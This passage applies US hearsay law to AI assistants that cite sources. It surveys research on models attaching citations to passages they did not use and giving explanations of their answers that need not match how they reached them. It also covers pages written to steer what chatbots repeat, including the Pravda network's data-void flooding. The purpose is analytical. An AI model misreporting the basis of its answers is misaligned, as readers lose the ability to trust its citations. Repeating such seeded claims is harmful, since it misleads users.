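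These approaches would probably lead to the same result for the AI-written contract summary. Bellin would treat its row on early termination as hearsay that needs an exception. The company could not satisfy Rule 707 either, because it has no record of the facts the summary rests on. The results would differ more for a well-tested system whose output does not fit any hearsay exception. Rule 707 is the better model for designing assistants, since repeated testing can show which kinds of question a system answers well.

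Rule 707, the federal proposal, is not in force, and the revised version would need another round of public comment before it could take effect. Bellin's abstract says the proposal did not survive public comment, which is true only of the original version. According to Lexvisio, the committee's meeting with technical experts and practitioners is set for October 15, 2026. Law360 reports that officials are moving toward shelving the project, and mentions disagreements over how to define AI and concern about the burden on litigators.

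### What questioning a model can reveal

The claim that nobody can cross-examine an AI process is less convincing for a chatbot than for a breath-alcohol machine, because anyone can question a chatbot for hours. Roth suggested in 2017 that courts might one day allow such questioning of systems that can answer, to clear up ambiguities, put hypothetical cases or probe inconsistencies. Welton (2024) rejects some judges' view that confronting a machine is impossible or impractical.

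The most useful questions lead to something the questioner can check. If the manager asks "Does any other clause limit clause 14?" the assistant may search again and find clause 22. She can then read that clause herself, so it hardly matters whether the assistant's first answer was careless.

Questions about how a model produced an answer are much less useful. If she asks "Where did you get ninety days?" the model generates a plausible explanation, which may not describe what happened. ChatGPT's assurances to the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* were no more reliable than its citations. A human witness can also invent an explanation, but unlike a model, she risks prosecution if she lies under oath.

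Cross-examination has limits with people too. Roth argues in *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law* that courts rely on it too much even for eyewitnesses and experts. An honest eyewitness who has identified the wrong man will repeat the mistake under questioning. Information about the lighting or how the police ran the identification might reveal more.

### Whether the answer came from the cited passage

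Rule 602 excludes testimony from a witness without personal knowledge, even if she is right. Someone who testifies that a traffic light was red because it usually is at that hour may be correct, but she did not see it. A citation has a similar defect when it is supported but not faithful, as when a model cites clause 14 for a figure that appears there but that the model actually drew from its training.

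Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful if the cited document was among those the system retrieved, supports the statement, and causally affected it. They contrast this with post-rationalization, in which a model answers from its training and then finds a passage to cite. The resulting answer can look exactly like one that came from the passage.

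*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) uses activation patching, which swaps internal signals between runs, to find the parts of a model that affect its citations. The paper concludes that researchers have to look inside the model to assess faithfulness. A single answer cannot show where a claim came from, but researchers can learn something without looking inside the model by changing the documents and running it again.

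Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model that Cohere had trained to produce answers with citations. They gave it questions from real users and five Wikipedia passages for each. They then took a short phrase from an answer, such as "Emperor penguin," appended it to a different document, and ran the question again. A document that merely contains those two words is poor evidence for a claim about the largest penguin, so a model that cites it is probably matching words.

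The model cited the altered document in 12 percent of cases when the document was random, 57 percent when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55 percent when the model had already cited it for something else. The 57 percent figure comes from documents that the researchers had altered to attract a citation, so it does not show that 57 percent of the model's ordinary citations were unfaithful, although the paper's abstract describes the result as up to 57 percent of citations lacking faithfulness. The test also covered only one model, and adding the words could have changed how the model processed the question.

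Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and compared the results with runs in which they added nothing. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers added four words from that answer to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the episode.

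Across three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the model moved its citation to an altered passage for 145 of 1,123 claims, or 13 percent. On a set based on web pages, it did so for 3 percent. Part of the gap from the earlier result of 57 percent arises because Wallat and colleagues counted only cases where the original statement reappeared in the new answer, which happened 63 to 70 percent of the time. Counting every case would lower their figure to roughly 36 to 40 percent, still much higher than 13 or 3 percent.

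The researchers had selected passages that the model already cited elsewhere in its answer, so in the control runs, with no added words, it cited them in 100 percent of cases. After the change, it still cited them in 79 to 90 percent of cases, which could be mistaken for widespread post-rationalization if the selection is overlooked. Counting only citations attached to the claim in question avoids this problem.

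Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that developers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct final answers. None was clearly more faithful than the original model. The study was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points, so it could have missed a smaller improvement. The result makes sense, since a reward for correct answers doesn't depend on whether the model cites the passage it used.

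### How often models answer from memory

Moving a citation shows that a model attaches citations carelessly, but the answer may still have come from a retrieved passage. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested the answer more directly. They found a number, usually a date, that appeared in both an answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. The model had used the passages if it gave the false number, and had answered from memory if it repeated the original.

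Across six models, 1.2 to 15.7 percent of the classifiable claims came from memory. Among the five Qwen models, the rate generally rose with size, from 1.2 percent for the smallest to 13.3 percent for the largest. A Llama model about half the size of the largest Qwen had the highest rate. The largest model had only 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, so the results may not carry over to today's leading systems.

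The rates also depend on how implausible the false number is. One Qwen model answered from memory 4.6 percent of the time when the researchers moved dates by 2 to 5 years, and 16.3 percent of the time when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. A model that rejects an absurd date might have relied on the passage if the date had been realistic.

An early version of the test overstated the problem because the researchers had changed the text of passages but not their titles. A model could read "2016 Summer Olympics" in a title, ignore the false year below it, and appear to answer from memory. Correcting this cut the rates roughly in half.

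The four larger models attached citations to 89 to 100 percent of the claims they made from memory, about the same share as for claims they drew from the passages. A citation is therefore not evidence that the model used a source.

The paper also reports that standard software for checking support could not distinguish the two kinds of claim better than chance. It attributes this to the way a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with it. That is a good explanation for ordinary use, but not for this experiment, because the researchers had removed the original number from every passage and so none agreed with the claims from memory. For one model, the cited passage lacked the claimed number in all 35 cases, and a careful reader would have noticed. The experiment mainly shows that the checking software missed wrong dates.

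In about a quarter of all cases, the largest Qwen model gave a better answer, which included the false date from the passage, the date from its training, and a warning that the source appeared to be wrong. This keeps each claim attached to its source, as the manager's assistant should when the email and the contract disagree.

Faithfulness matters more when the reader does not check the citation, because she is then trusting the way the assistant reached its answer. If the assistant recalls "ninety days" from other contracts and cites clause 14, the manager can still open clause 14 and confirm the period herself. Abbas and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that a passage cannot confirm a claim it did not produce.

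### Substitutes for cross-examination

The simplest substitute is to ask the same question several times and compare the answers, as a lawyer looks for inconsistencies in a witness's statements. If each run had an independent 20 percent chance of error, at least three of five runs would be wrong only about 6 percent of the time. But runs that use the same documents are not independent. If the search returns the employee's email every time and misses clause 22, all five answers will probably be wrong. Developers can also set a model to choose the most probable next word every time, which makes repeated runs almost useless as a check.

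A user may also be tempted to repeat a question until she gets the answer she wants. Roth describes a New York prosecution, the Hillary case, in which two DNA programs disagreed about whether the defendant had probably contributed to a sample. The district attorney had looked for a program that would include him as a contributor. Roth suggests requiring prosecutors to disclose every run, and perhaps requiring a second program to agree before a case can proceed. An assistant could similarly log all its answers to a question, including those the user rejected.

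Another method is to remove the cited passage and see whether the answer changes. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) defines a score for this, where *d* is the document and *c* is the claim:

CAS(d, c) = Pr(c | d present) − Pr(c | d removed)

Suppose the model has a 95 percent chance of answering "ninety days" with clause 14 in the context window and a 90 percent chance without it. The score is 0.05, so clause 14 made little difference. The model may have relied on its training, or it may have relied on the employee's email, which was still in the window and gave the same figure. In the tests by Abbas and colleagues, removing one passage at a time identified claims made from memory only slightly better than chance.

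Changing the passage is more informative because the original answer then conflicts with the documents. A developer could replace "ninety" with "sixty" in clause 14, the email and the summary, then ask the question again. If the answer is still ninety, the model is not taking it from the documents. This works well for numbers and dates, but not every answer contains one that a tester can change. Abbas and colleagues found a suitable number in about 70 percent of answers to short factual questions, but in only 16.5 percent of answers to questions that needed longer explanations.

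They also tested ways of detecting claims from memory without changing the documents. The best signals compared the model's probabilities for the key word with and without the retrieved passages. At best, about 45 percent of the claims that the detector flagged came from memory. If missing such a claim is *c* times as bad as a false alarm, flagging is worthwhile only when the share of correct flags exceeds 1/(1 + *c*). If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent, which the detector doesn't reach. If a miss is three times as bad, the threshold falls to 25 percent, but flagging still brought no benefit for three of the six models. Detection is difficult partly because the signals mostly reflect what a model could have answered without the passages. One model could have answered without them for 220 claims, but it followed the altered passages anyway in 191 of those cases.

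Independent validation tests whether a system is usually right, without examining how it reached a particular answer. A developer collects questions with known answers, runs the system on all of them and counts the errors. Using more questions gives a more precise estimate of the error rate. A system that makes no mistakes on 100 questions could still have a true error rate of about 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

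The choice of test questions matters more. Roth warns that developers often validate forensic software under ideal conditions, while investigators use it on the samples that human analysts find too difficult. An average can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose an assistant gets 1 percent of ordinary contract questions wrong, and 40 percent of those that depend on two distant clauses. If only one test question in twenty is of the second type, the overall error rate will be about 3 percent.

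*Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* proposes that defense lawyers test software on the examples most relevant to their own case. The purchasing manager's company could do the same before relying on its assistant. It could collect old contracts in which a later clause limits the right to terminate, have a lawyer write the correct answers, and compare the assistant's answers with them. It could repeat the test whenever the developer changes the model or the search system.

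## Which secondhand sources may be trusted: the hearsay exceptions

Testing can show how often an assistant is right, but the assistant still has to choose between secondhand sources that disagree. Courts also have to decide which secondhand sources to trust, because if they excluded all hearsay, they would lose bank statements, rainfall records and medical charts. The exceptions to the hearsay rule let courts admit statements made in circumstances that suggest the statements are reliable.

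The drafters' notes in the US Code (2013) call these circumstances guarantees of trustworthiness, strong enough to excuse a party from bringing the declarant to court. John Henry Wigmore, whom the Second Circuit's *Hoffman v. Palmer* (1942) quotes at length, described three kinds. The declarant may have had no reason to lie, known that a lie would be easy to catch or punish, or spoken so publicly that someone would have corrected a mistake.

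An exception may cover only part of what someone said. A patient has a strong reason to tell a doctor the truth, so a court can admit his statement that a car hit him. But it would not ordinarily admit his remark that the car ran a red light, because that has no bearing on his treatment.

Some exceptions reduce one danger of hearsay but not another. Rule 803(2) admits statements that people make under the stress of a startling event, on the theory that they had no time to invent a story. Critics objected as early as 1928 that excitement also makes people worse observers.

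### Business records

Suppose a clerk at the manager's company logs each of the supplier's deliveries as the truck arrives. If the company sued over late deliveries, it could offer the log under Rule 803(6) without calling the clerk. The text published by the US House of Representatives sets five conditions:

- Someone with knowledge made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time of the event.
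- The organization kept the record in the course of a regular activity.
- Making such records was a regular practice of that activity.
- A custodian or other qualified witness establishes all this, in person or by certificate.
- The opponent does not show that the source of the information, or the way someone prepared the record, makes it untrustworthy.

The drafters' notes give several reasons to trust such records. Businesses check them, and the employees who make them have a duty to be accurate and develop habits of precision through repetition. Businesses also rely on them. If the company pays the supplier's invoices from the log, someone will probably notice a wrong entry within weeks.

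There was also a practical reason. The US Supreme Court recounts in *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943) that prosecutors in one case could not use a bank's books because the law required the bookkeeper who made each entry to identify it. The bank had 18 bookkeepers, who made the entries on machines.

The employee's email about the negotiations would probably not meet these conditions, because she was not keeping a regular record and nobody relied on the email to run the business. If the clerk copied an outsider's complaint into the log, the complaint would need a separate justification.

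### Public records and learned treatises

Rule 803(8) admits records of a public office's activities and of matters that officials observed while under a legal duty to report. In civil cases, and against the government in criminal cases, it also admits factual findings from an authorized investigation. The drafters assumed that officials do their duty and are unlikely to remember the details without the record.

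Findings in official reports have caused more disagreement than observations. One appeals court admitted a Bureau of Mines report on the cause of a gas tank explosion, while another excluded a state fire marshal's report on the cause of a gas explosion. The drafters suggested that courts consider how soon the investigation took place, how skilled the investigator was, whether there was a hearing, and whether anyone had a motive to slant the result.

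Rule 803(18) admits statements from treatises, periodicals and pamphlets if an expert testifies that the publication is a reliable authority or the judge takes judicial notice that it is. Their authors have reputations to lose and write mainly for other professionals, who will notice errors. The exception applies only when an expert witness relies on the passage or a lawyer puts it to an expert in cross-examination. The lawyer may read the passage to the jury, but the publication does not become an exhibit.

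The drafters imposed these limits because jurors could misunderstand or misapply a technical text without help. An assistant that quotes a cardiology textbook to a patient gives her the text without an expert to explain it. Ranking medical textbooks above health forums would therefore satisfy only part of the exception. The assistant would also need to check that the passage applied to her, or send her to someone who could.

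### Statements against interest

Suppose a driver for a freight company admitted in a letter that he had left a shipment out in the rain, and then died. Rule 804(b)(3) would probably admit the letter. The rule applies when the person who made a statement is unavailable to testify and the statement was so contrary to their financial or legal interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. People seldom invent facts that could cost them money or expose them to prosecution, although they can be mistaken about them.

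In a criminal case, a confession by someone other than the defendant also needs corroborating circumstances that clearly indicate its trustworthiness. Some courts had considered only the circumstances of the confession itself, such as its timing and spontaneity. A 2024 amendment, explained in the note to *Rule 804. Exceptions to the Rule Against Hearsay* in the Federal Rules of Evidence, requires courts to also consider outside evidence that supports or undermines the confession, such as evidence that the person who confessed was near the scene or in another city.

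This exception depends on the claim as well as the speaker. A manufacturer's announcement that its heater can catch fire deserves more trust than its announcement that the heater is safe. A system that gives each website a single reliability score would treat the two alike.

### The residual exception

Because no list of exceptions could cover every reliable statement, Rule 807 lets a judge admit hearsay that fits none of the others. The statement must have sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness, considering the circumstances in which it was made and any corroborating evidence. It must also be more probative on the point than any other evidence the party offering it could obtain with reasonable effort. That party must give the opponent notice of the statement's substance and the declarant's name.

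*Dallas County v. Commercial Union Assurance Co.* (1961), decided before the Federal Rules, shows the kind of statement that needs such an exception. The clock tower of an Alabama courthouse collapsed, and the county blamed lightning because the debris contained charred timber. The insurers offered a 58-year-old newspaper story about a fire in the courthouse during its construction, which could explain the charring. A reporter was unlikely to invent a fire in the middle of town, because readers could have seen that it had not happened, and few witnesses could have remembered the fire by the time of the trial. The appeals court approved the use of the story.

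Unlike the original-document rule, the requirement to look for better evidence covers events as well as the contents of documents. By analogy, an assistant asked about late deliveries would have to look for the delivery log before relying on a colleague's emailed complaint.

### Why old documents lost their exception

Rule 803(16) used to admit statements in any authentic document at least 20 years old. An old document usually predates the dispute, so its author had no reason to shape it for the trial. But the *Report to the Standing Committee* (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2016) called the rationale questionable, because a document "does not magically become reliable" with age.

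The growth of electronic records made this weakness more serious. By 2016, early websites and the first large collections of email were nearly twenty years old, and the exception required no evidence that their contents were reliable. The committee first proposed abolishing the exception. The final amendment, which appears in the US Courts' *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence*, took effect in 2017 and kept the exception only for documents prepared before January 1, 1998. Parties in cases about pollution or slow-developing diseases often need old paper files.

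*Amending the Ancient Documents Hearsay Exception* described the danger from stockpiled electronic records as theoretical. That is a fair objection to the timing of the amendment, but it does little to defend age as a test of reliability. A false claim on a web page from 2003 is no more likely to be true because the page is still online.

The committee also considered keeping the exception for all paper documents but decided that it could not draw a useful line between paper and electronic ones, because people print electronic files and scan paper ones. A scan made today of a letter from 1995 still counts as a document from 1995, but any text added after the cutoff does not qualify. An assistant that uses web pages needs to make the same distinction, because a page's owner may have added a sentence long after the page's original date.

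### The railway's accident report

On Christmas Day 1940, a train hit a Ford coupe at a crossing in West Stockbridge, Massachusetts. The crash badly injured the driver, Hoffman, and killed his wife. He sued the railway's trustees, claiming that the train had sounded no bell or whistle and had no proper headlight. Two days after the accident, a railway official interviewed the engineer, with a representative of the state utilities commission present. The engineer died before the trial, so the railway offered his signed statement as a business record.

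The railway argued that it regularly took such statements. The trial judge excluded this one, and the jury awarded Hoffman a total of about $34,000. Both higher courts agreed that the statement was inadmissible, though for somewhat different reasons.

The Second Circuit focused on motive. The engineer had a strong motive to say that he had rung the bell, and his employer was unlikely to punish him for an error in its favor. The judges compared his statement to the reports that ships' captains file after an accident, in which, as an earlier court had complained, "the waves are almost always mountain high."

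The Supreme Court focused on why the records were made. A railway needs payrolls, accounts and bills of lading to run trains, but the "primary utility" of accident statements "is in litigating, not in railroading." If regular preparation were enough to make a record admissible, any company could routinely record its own version of every accident and then offer those records at trial.

Neither explanation makes a complete rule. The drafters of the Federal Rules were uneasy about a test based on motive, because businesses keep many ordinary records in their own interest. A dissenting Second Circuit judge had said that such a test could exclude almost any grocer's account book. A test based on purpose also has difficulties, since some courts admitted accident reports that companies were legally required to make. Rule 803(6) therefore accepts regularly kept records but lets the opponent show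 that a particular one is untrustworthy.

The Second Circuit drew on two older cases that show that a document's admissibility can depend on how it is used. In one, a court admitted a streetcar conductor's trip report as evidence of whether a woman had been a passenger. In the other, a court excluded a conductor's report on an accident involving his own car. Both conductors wrote their reports as part of their jobs, but only the second was writing about something for which his employer might have to pay.

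*Palmer* suggests asking who made a document, why, and what that person stood to gain or lose by getting it wrong. For example, the supplier's dispatch records are probably a better source on late deliveries than the page on its website advertising "reliable delivery." Its staff need accurate records to send out invoices, but the page can attract customers even if it is inaccurate. The AI summary of the contract is a poor source even though there was no motive to mislead, because nobody relied on it or checked it, so nothing would have exposed the error.

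### How models choose between conflicting texts

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected web passages that gave opposite answers to questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They showed a model one passage for "yes" and one for "no," in both orders, told it to use only those texts, and recorded which passage its answer matched. A passage's win rate was the share of these trials in which the model's answer matched it.

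Passages that closely matched the question tended to win. Their win rate correlated strongly with the similarity score a search system would use in every model except GPT-4. Readability and variety of vocabulary made no difference.

The researchers then edited passages to see what would change the results. Adding scientific references to a passage or rewriting it in a neutral tone had little effect or made it less successful. Starting a passage with "The following text is about the question" and the question itself made it win substantially more often, although this added no evidence. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end.

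We can't learn much from these results about how models treat a known source, because the researchers removed web addresses and publication dates. The models tested are also old. But the results suggest that relevance can count twice in a RAG system, once when the search selects a passage and again when the model answers. In the contract example, this would favor the employee's email at both steps.

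### How models choose between named sources

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, did the reverse, keeping the texts equally plausible and changing only their sources. They wrote 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and things, such as two different nationalities for the same woman. They attributed each version to an invented government agency, newspaper, private individual or social media user. For each pair, they measured

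source preference = P(A | with sources) − P(A | without sources)

where P(A) is the probability that the model chooses version A. If a model chose A half the time with no sources named, and 65 percent of the time when A came from a civil registry and B from a social media user, the preference would be 0.15.

Overall, the 13 open-weight models ranked government sources first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users last. Eleven preferred both government sources and newspapers to both individuals and social media users. All 13 tended to favor newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title had only a weak effect.

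A court might find this order reasonable, but repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the preference. Repetition deserves weight only if the sources are independent. Suppose a registry is right 90 percent of the time and three individuals who contradict it are each right 70 percent of the time. If there are only two possible answers, equally likely beforehand, and the individuals reached theirs separately, their answer has a 59 percent chance of being correct. If two of them copied from the third, the registry's answer has a 79 percent chance of being correct.

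Schuster and colleagues used additional training to reduce the effect of repetition by 79.2 percent in the best case, while keeping at least 72.5 percent of the original preferences. The test used short, artificial tables, and the models, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, are well behind today's best.

Many of the models chose an answer when they had no basis for one. When two claims are equally plausible and no sources are given, the right choice is the option "Can't be answered." The 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model gave that option an average probability of 0.2 percent, compared with 59.4 percent for the Qwen2.5 model of the same size. Naming the sources made little difference for most models.

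Asking a model which sources it rates as credible is a poor way to predict its answers. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the models' stated preferences were significantly opposite to the ones they showed when resolving conflicts. Wan and colleagues had earlier found little correlation between the passages that models rated as convincing and the ones that determined their answers.

A model's confidence may not help either. *From Evidence to Belief (2025)* found that when models were given unreliable evidence, their confidence did not properly reflect its unreliability, even when the evidence helped them reach the right answer. So when an assistant says it is "fairly sure", the manager learns little about the quality of its sources.

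### Pages written for AI systems

The equivalent of the railway's accident report is a web page written mainly for AI systems to repeat. Marketers call one version of this generative engine optimization. Wan and colleagues point out that their findings could help a company get its products into more AI answers. A supplier could publish a page headed "Is this the most reliable supplier of industrial valves?" and answer "yes" below. The page would be authentic, unlike the forged and planted documents discussed earlier, and an assistant could quote it accurately.

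A page is not unreliable merely because it was written for machines. A hospital might put patients' questions in its headings so that AI systems find the right advice, just as a grocer keeps accounts partly to collect what customers owe him. The stronger warning sign is that the author gains if AI systems repeat the claim and loses nothing if it is false.

The best-known suspected example is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in many languages and have few human readers. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported an audit of ten chatbots. NewsGuard prompted each chatbot three times about each of 15 false claims the network had spread: with a neutral question, with a question that assumed the claim was true, and with a request from someone who wanted to spread it. The chatbots repeated the false claim in about a third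 of the 450 answers, and 56 answers linked to the network's sites.

Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues found much lower rates in a study published that August in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok questions based on the network's claims. About 5 percent of answers repeated disinformation, and 8 percent referred to the network's sites, usually with a warning that the claim was unverified or disputed. The researchers blamed "data voids," subjects that reliable outlets have covered so little that a search returns almost nothing but the network's sites.

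The two studies differ less on links than on repeated claims. The 56 NewsGuard answers with links are 12 percent of its total, compared with 8 percent in the academic study. For repeated claims, the figures are 33 percent and 5 percent. The choice of prompts probably explains part of that larger gap. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were written as if by a propagandist, and a chatbot can write a false story on request without reading any of the network's pages. The studies also used different chatbots and questions, so their rates are not directly comparable.

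The academic study gives good reason to doubt that the network has broadly corrupted chatbots, but data voids and deliberate influence can occur together. A network that publishes on a huge scale will fill many of these voids, whether or not it aims at them. The repetition effect that Schuster and colleagues measured could then make things worse, because one claim on 150 sites can look like 150 sources. Under *Palmer*, publishing every day would not make the network more trustworthy.

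Publishing more pages that are reliable would help fill data voids, but no developer can write them all. An assistant could at least detect when all its results on a subject come from one publisher, or from sites that copy one another, and tell the user that it found no independent source.

### Where a ranking by category goes wrong

The hearsay exceptions govern whether a statement can be admitted as evidence, not how much weight it deserves, so jurors may believe a neighbor over a government report. The exceptions therefore provide no ranking of sources for AI systems to adopt, with public records at the top, then business records, and so on down to social media.

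Official records can also be wrong. A company register will show the supplier's old address for years if nobody files a change. A government may also have interests to protect, and a ministry's report on its own failure is more like the railway's accident report than a rainfall record. Rule 803(8) partly accounts for this by excluding investigators' findings when prosecutors offer them against a defendant. *Whose Facts Win?* found that models generally favored government sources, but it did not test whether the preference weakened when the government had something to gain.

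All the agencies and newspapers in that experiment were fictional, so an official-sounding name was enough to affect the answers. Anyone can call a website a "Civil Registry" or claim a large circulation, so an assistant should authenticate a source before giving it any credit for its category. Sources' ratings of their own quality are no safer to rely on. *Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026) cites work by Prakash showing that a system that chooses between AI agents by their self-reported quality can do worse than one that chooses at random.

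Developers could grade sources on their past accuracy instead. Raja tested this on 20,000 claims from physics textbooks, using a scheme adapted from the methods that Islamic scholars developed for judging reports about the Prophet Muhammad. An audit of some of the claims produced the correct grades for three of four sources. The fourth, which had the highest error rate, appeared too rarely in the audited claims to receive a grade. The same would happen with a new website with only a few pages, so a system should not treat a source as reliable just because it has no record of errors.

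Even two good sources of the same kind can conflict. The supplier's log might show a shipment leaving on March 3, while the manager's company recorded its arrival on March 9, two days after the deadline. Both are business records, and both may be accurate. To decide whether the delivery was late, the assistant would have to check whether the contract's deadline applies to the day the goods leave or the day they arrive.

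## Chains of secondhand statements

The clerks who kept those two delivery logs presumably saw the goods themselves. The writers of many other records got their information from someone else, who may have got it from a third person. Lawyers call this hearsay within hearsay. AI systems produce something similar when one model answers from another's summary of an email about a meeting.

### Rule 805

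Under Rule 805, as printed in the US Code, a court may admit hearsay within hearsay if each part of the combined statement fits an exception to the hearsay rule. The drafters give the example of a hospital record that lists a patient's age as reported by his wife. The hospital's entry qualifies as a regular record, but that exception does not cover what his wife told the staff, because she was not doing the hospital's work. Her statement needs its own exception, and it fits the one for statements made to help a doctor with diagnosis or treatment.

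A layer can also be acceptable without an exception if it is not hearsay, according to the comment in Tennessee Courts' *Rule 805*. Suppose a maintenance log notes that a worker warned the manager about a loose shelf. If a visitor injured by the shelf offers the log only to prove that the manager was warned, the log entry needs an exception but the worker's warning does not.

A court has to know what the layers are to apply the rule. The legal database vLex quotes a 2003 decision, *Burns v. Board of County Commissioners*, in which a man had passed a comment on to Burns but "may or may not have heard it himself." If he had not, the chain included at least one more speaker.

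New York Appellate Digest (2015) summarizes a case with a similar gap. A woman said that the defendants' car hit her as she walked across the street with the light in her favor. The defendants said she was riding a bicycle and darted out between two cars. A police report supported them, but the officer could not remember where he got the information, and the appeals court found that no hearsay exception applied. If he got it from the driver, the report only repeated the defendants' own account.

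### Johnson v. Lutz

In the leading case, *Johnson v. Lutz* (Hubbs, 1930), a man died when his motorcycle and the defendants' truck collided at a street intersection. The testimony conflicted sharply. The defendants offered a policeman's report of the accident, and the trial judge excluded it. Hubbs wrote for a unanimous New York Court of Appeals that the exclusion was correct.

The defendants had a good argument from the text of a 1928 statute. It admitted records that a business made in its regular course, and it defined "business" to include every kind of occupation. A writer's lack of personal knowledge could affect a record's weight but not its admissibility. Police officers regularly write accident reports, so the statute seemed to cover this one, even though the officer had arrived after the crash.

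Hubbs relied on the statute's purpose instead. Under a rule dating from 1815, a shopkeeper could use his account books as evidence only if, among other things, he had no clerk. The legislature wanted to spare larger firms from having to call every clerk who had sold an item to testify. Clerks have a duty to report their sales correctly, but the bystanders who spoke to the policeman had no such duty. The report did not even show whether they had seen the collision or were repeating what others had told them. The lower court, the New York Appellate Division, had made the same point in *Johnson v. Lutz* (1929) when it noted that the witnesses were not engaged in police business.

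The Federal Rules followed this decision, although Wigmore disagreed with it. The rules' drafters wrote that when the person supplying the information is not acting in the regular course of business, "an essential link is broken," and careful recording cannot repair it.

An AI summary of the employee's email has the same defect as the policeman's report. The model may have summarized her words perfectly, and the summary would then pass a check for citation support, but she had no duty to describe the contract accurately and may not have read it, so a better summarizer would not help.

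### How errors add up along a chain

Under Rule 805, courts examine each layer of hearsay separately, without asking how much doubt the layers create together. Each layer adds its own chance of error, so a combined statement is less trustworthy than any single layer, even if every layer qualifies for a hearsay exception. Hawaii has an identical rule, and the commentary in LegalFix's *Rule 805 Hearsay within hearsay* suggests instead that such a statement is no less trustworthy.

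Suppose a claim about the contract passes through four steps. An employee writes an email, software extracts the text, one model summarizes it, and another model answers from the summary. Each step preserves the claim correctly 95 percent of the time, the failures are independent, and no later step repairs an earlier mistake. Then

P(claim survives) = 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81

A reviewer who required 90 percent reliability would approve each step but reject the chain as a whole. For the chain to be 90 percent reliable, each step would have to be about 97.4 percent reliable.

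The assumption of independence makes the result somewhat pessimistic, because it puts the figure near the bottom of the possible range. If no two steps ever failed on the same claim, 80 percent of claims would survive. If all four steps failed on exactly the same claims, perhaps because those claims were unusually complicated, 95 percent would survive.

Courts can accept this because Rule 805 governs only admissibility. The jury can still give a long chain little weight, and Rule 806 lets the opponent attack each declarant's credibility as if that person had testified. A reader can do something similar only if the assistant shows her the chain. If it tells her only "You can leave on ninety days' notice", she can't tell that there were four steps to question.

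### When two chains agree

A second source seems to solve the problem. Each four-step chain has a 1 − 0.8145 = 0.1855 chance of delivering a corrupted claim, so if two chains are fully independent,

P(both corrupted) = 0.1855² ≈ 0.034

or 3.4 percent. Now suppose they share their first step, because both start from the same email. There is a 5 percent chance that the email is wrong, which corrupts both chains. There is a 95 percent chance that it is right, in which case each chain can still fail during its three remaining steps, with probability 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.1426. So

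P(both corrupted) = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1426² ≈ 0.069

Sharing one step out of four doubles the risk, from 3.4 to 6.9 percent.

The difference between independent chains and chains that share a first step is greater when the chains agree. Separate mistakes usually produce different wrong answers, so the reader can see that something is wrong, but a mistake in an email that both chains rely on tends to reach her twice in the same form. If separate mistakes match one time in ten, two chains that agree are wrong about 0.5 percent of the time when they are independent and about 5 percent of the time when they share a first step.

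In the contract example, the email and the AI summary both say that the company can leave on ninety days' notice. If the other system based its summary on the email, the manager has only one source, and the match between the two is no further evidence of what the contract says. Since nobody recorded what the system worked from, her assistant should not count the summary as confirmation.

Circular citation is worse, because the chain never reaches an original source. Suppose an employee pastes the summary's row on early termination into the company wiki. The assistant cites the wiki, someone saves the assistant's answer, and the other system uses the saved answer when it next updates its summary. Three documents now agree, and each has a citation that supports it. A reader who followed the citations backward would go from one document to the next and never reach the contract. Software can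 detect the loop if the documents record their sources. Dates also help, since a page cannot be the origin of a claim that appeared elsewhere a month earlier.

### Experiments with repeated rewriting

The 95 percent in these calculations is an assumption, but researchers have measured what happens when models repeatedly process a text. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) borrowed a method from research on human culture, in which each participant receives a text, produces a new version and passes it on. When language models took the place of people, the toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length of the texts drifted toward stable states. A bias too small to notice in one output could become obvious after the text had been passed on many times.

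In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) measured how facts were lost when small models translated short English texts into another language and back again, up to 100 times. One text was about a lorry driver fined after a load of slabs fell off the lorry and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. When the other language was Thai, the tenth version had a bus receiving a $50,000 fine, and the hundredth had a small car receiving $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a rock and an explosion.

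A separate model compared the facts in each version with the original. The losses were smallest with French, German and Dutch, and greatest with Thai. In the hardest test, each round took the text through four foreign languages and back to English, and two models shared the translating. After ten rounds, the original supported only about 5 percent of the facts in the text. Ten rounds involved fifty translations, so a steady loss of about 6 percent per translation would explain the result (0.943⁵⁰ ≈ 0.053). A steady loss doesn't fit the later rounds, because it would leave almost nothing by the hundredth, when the measured figure was still 4 percent.

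One test by Mohamed and colleagues suggests that the distortion can stop, although they call it unavoidable. When they set the temperature close to zero and translated through French, accuracy fell slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. Stricter instructions also reduced the losses. The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems.

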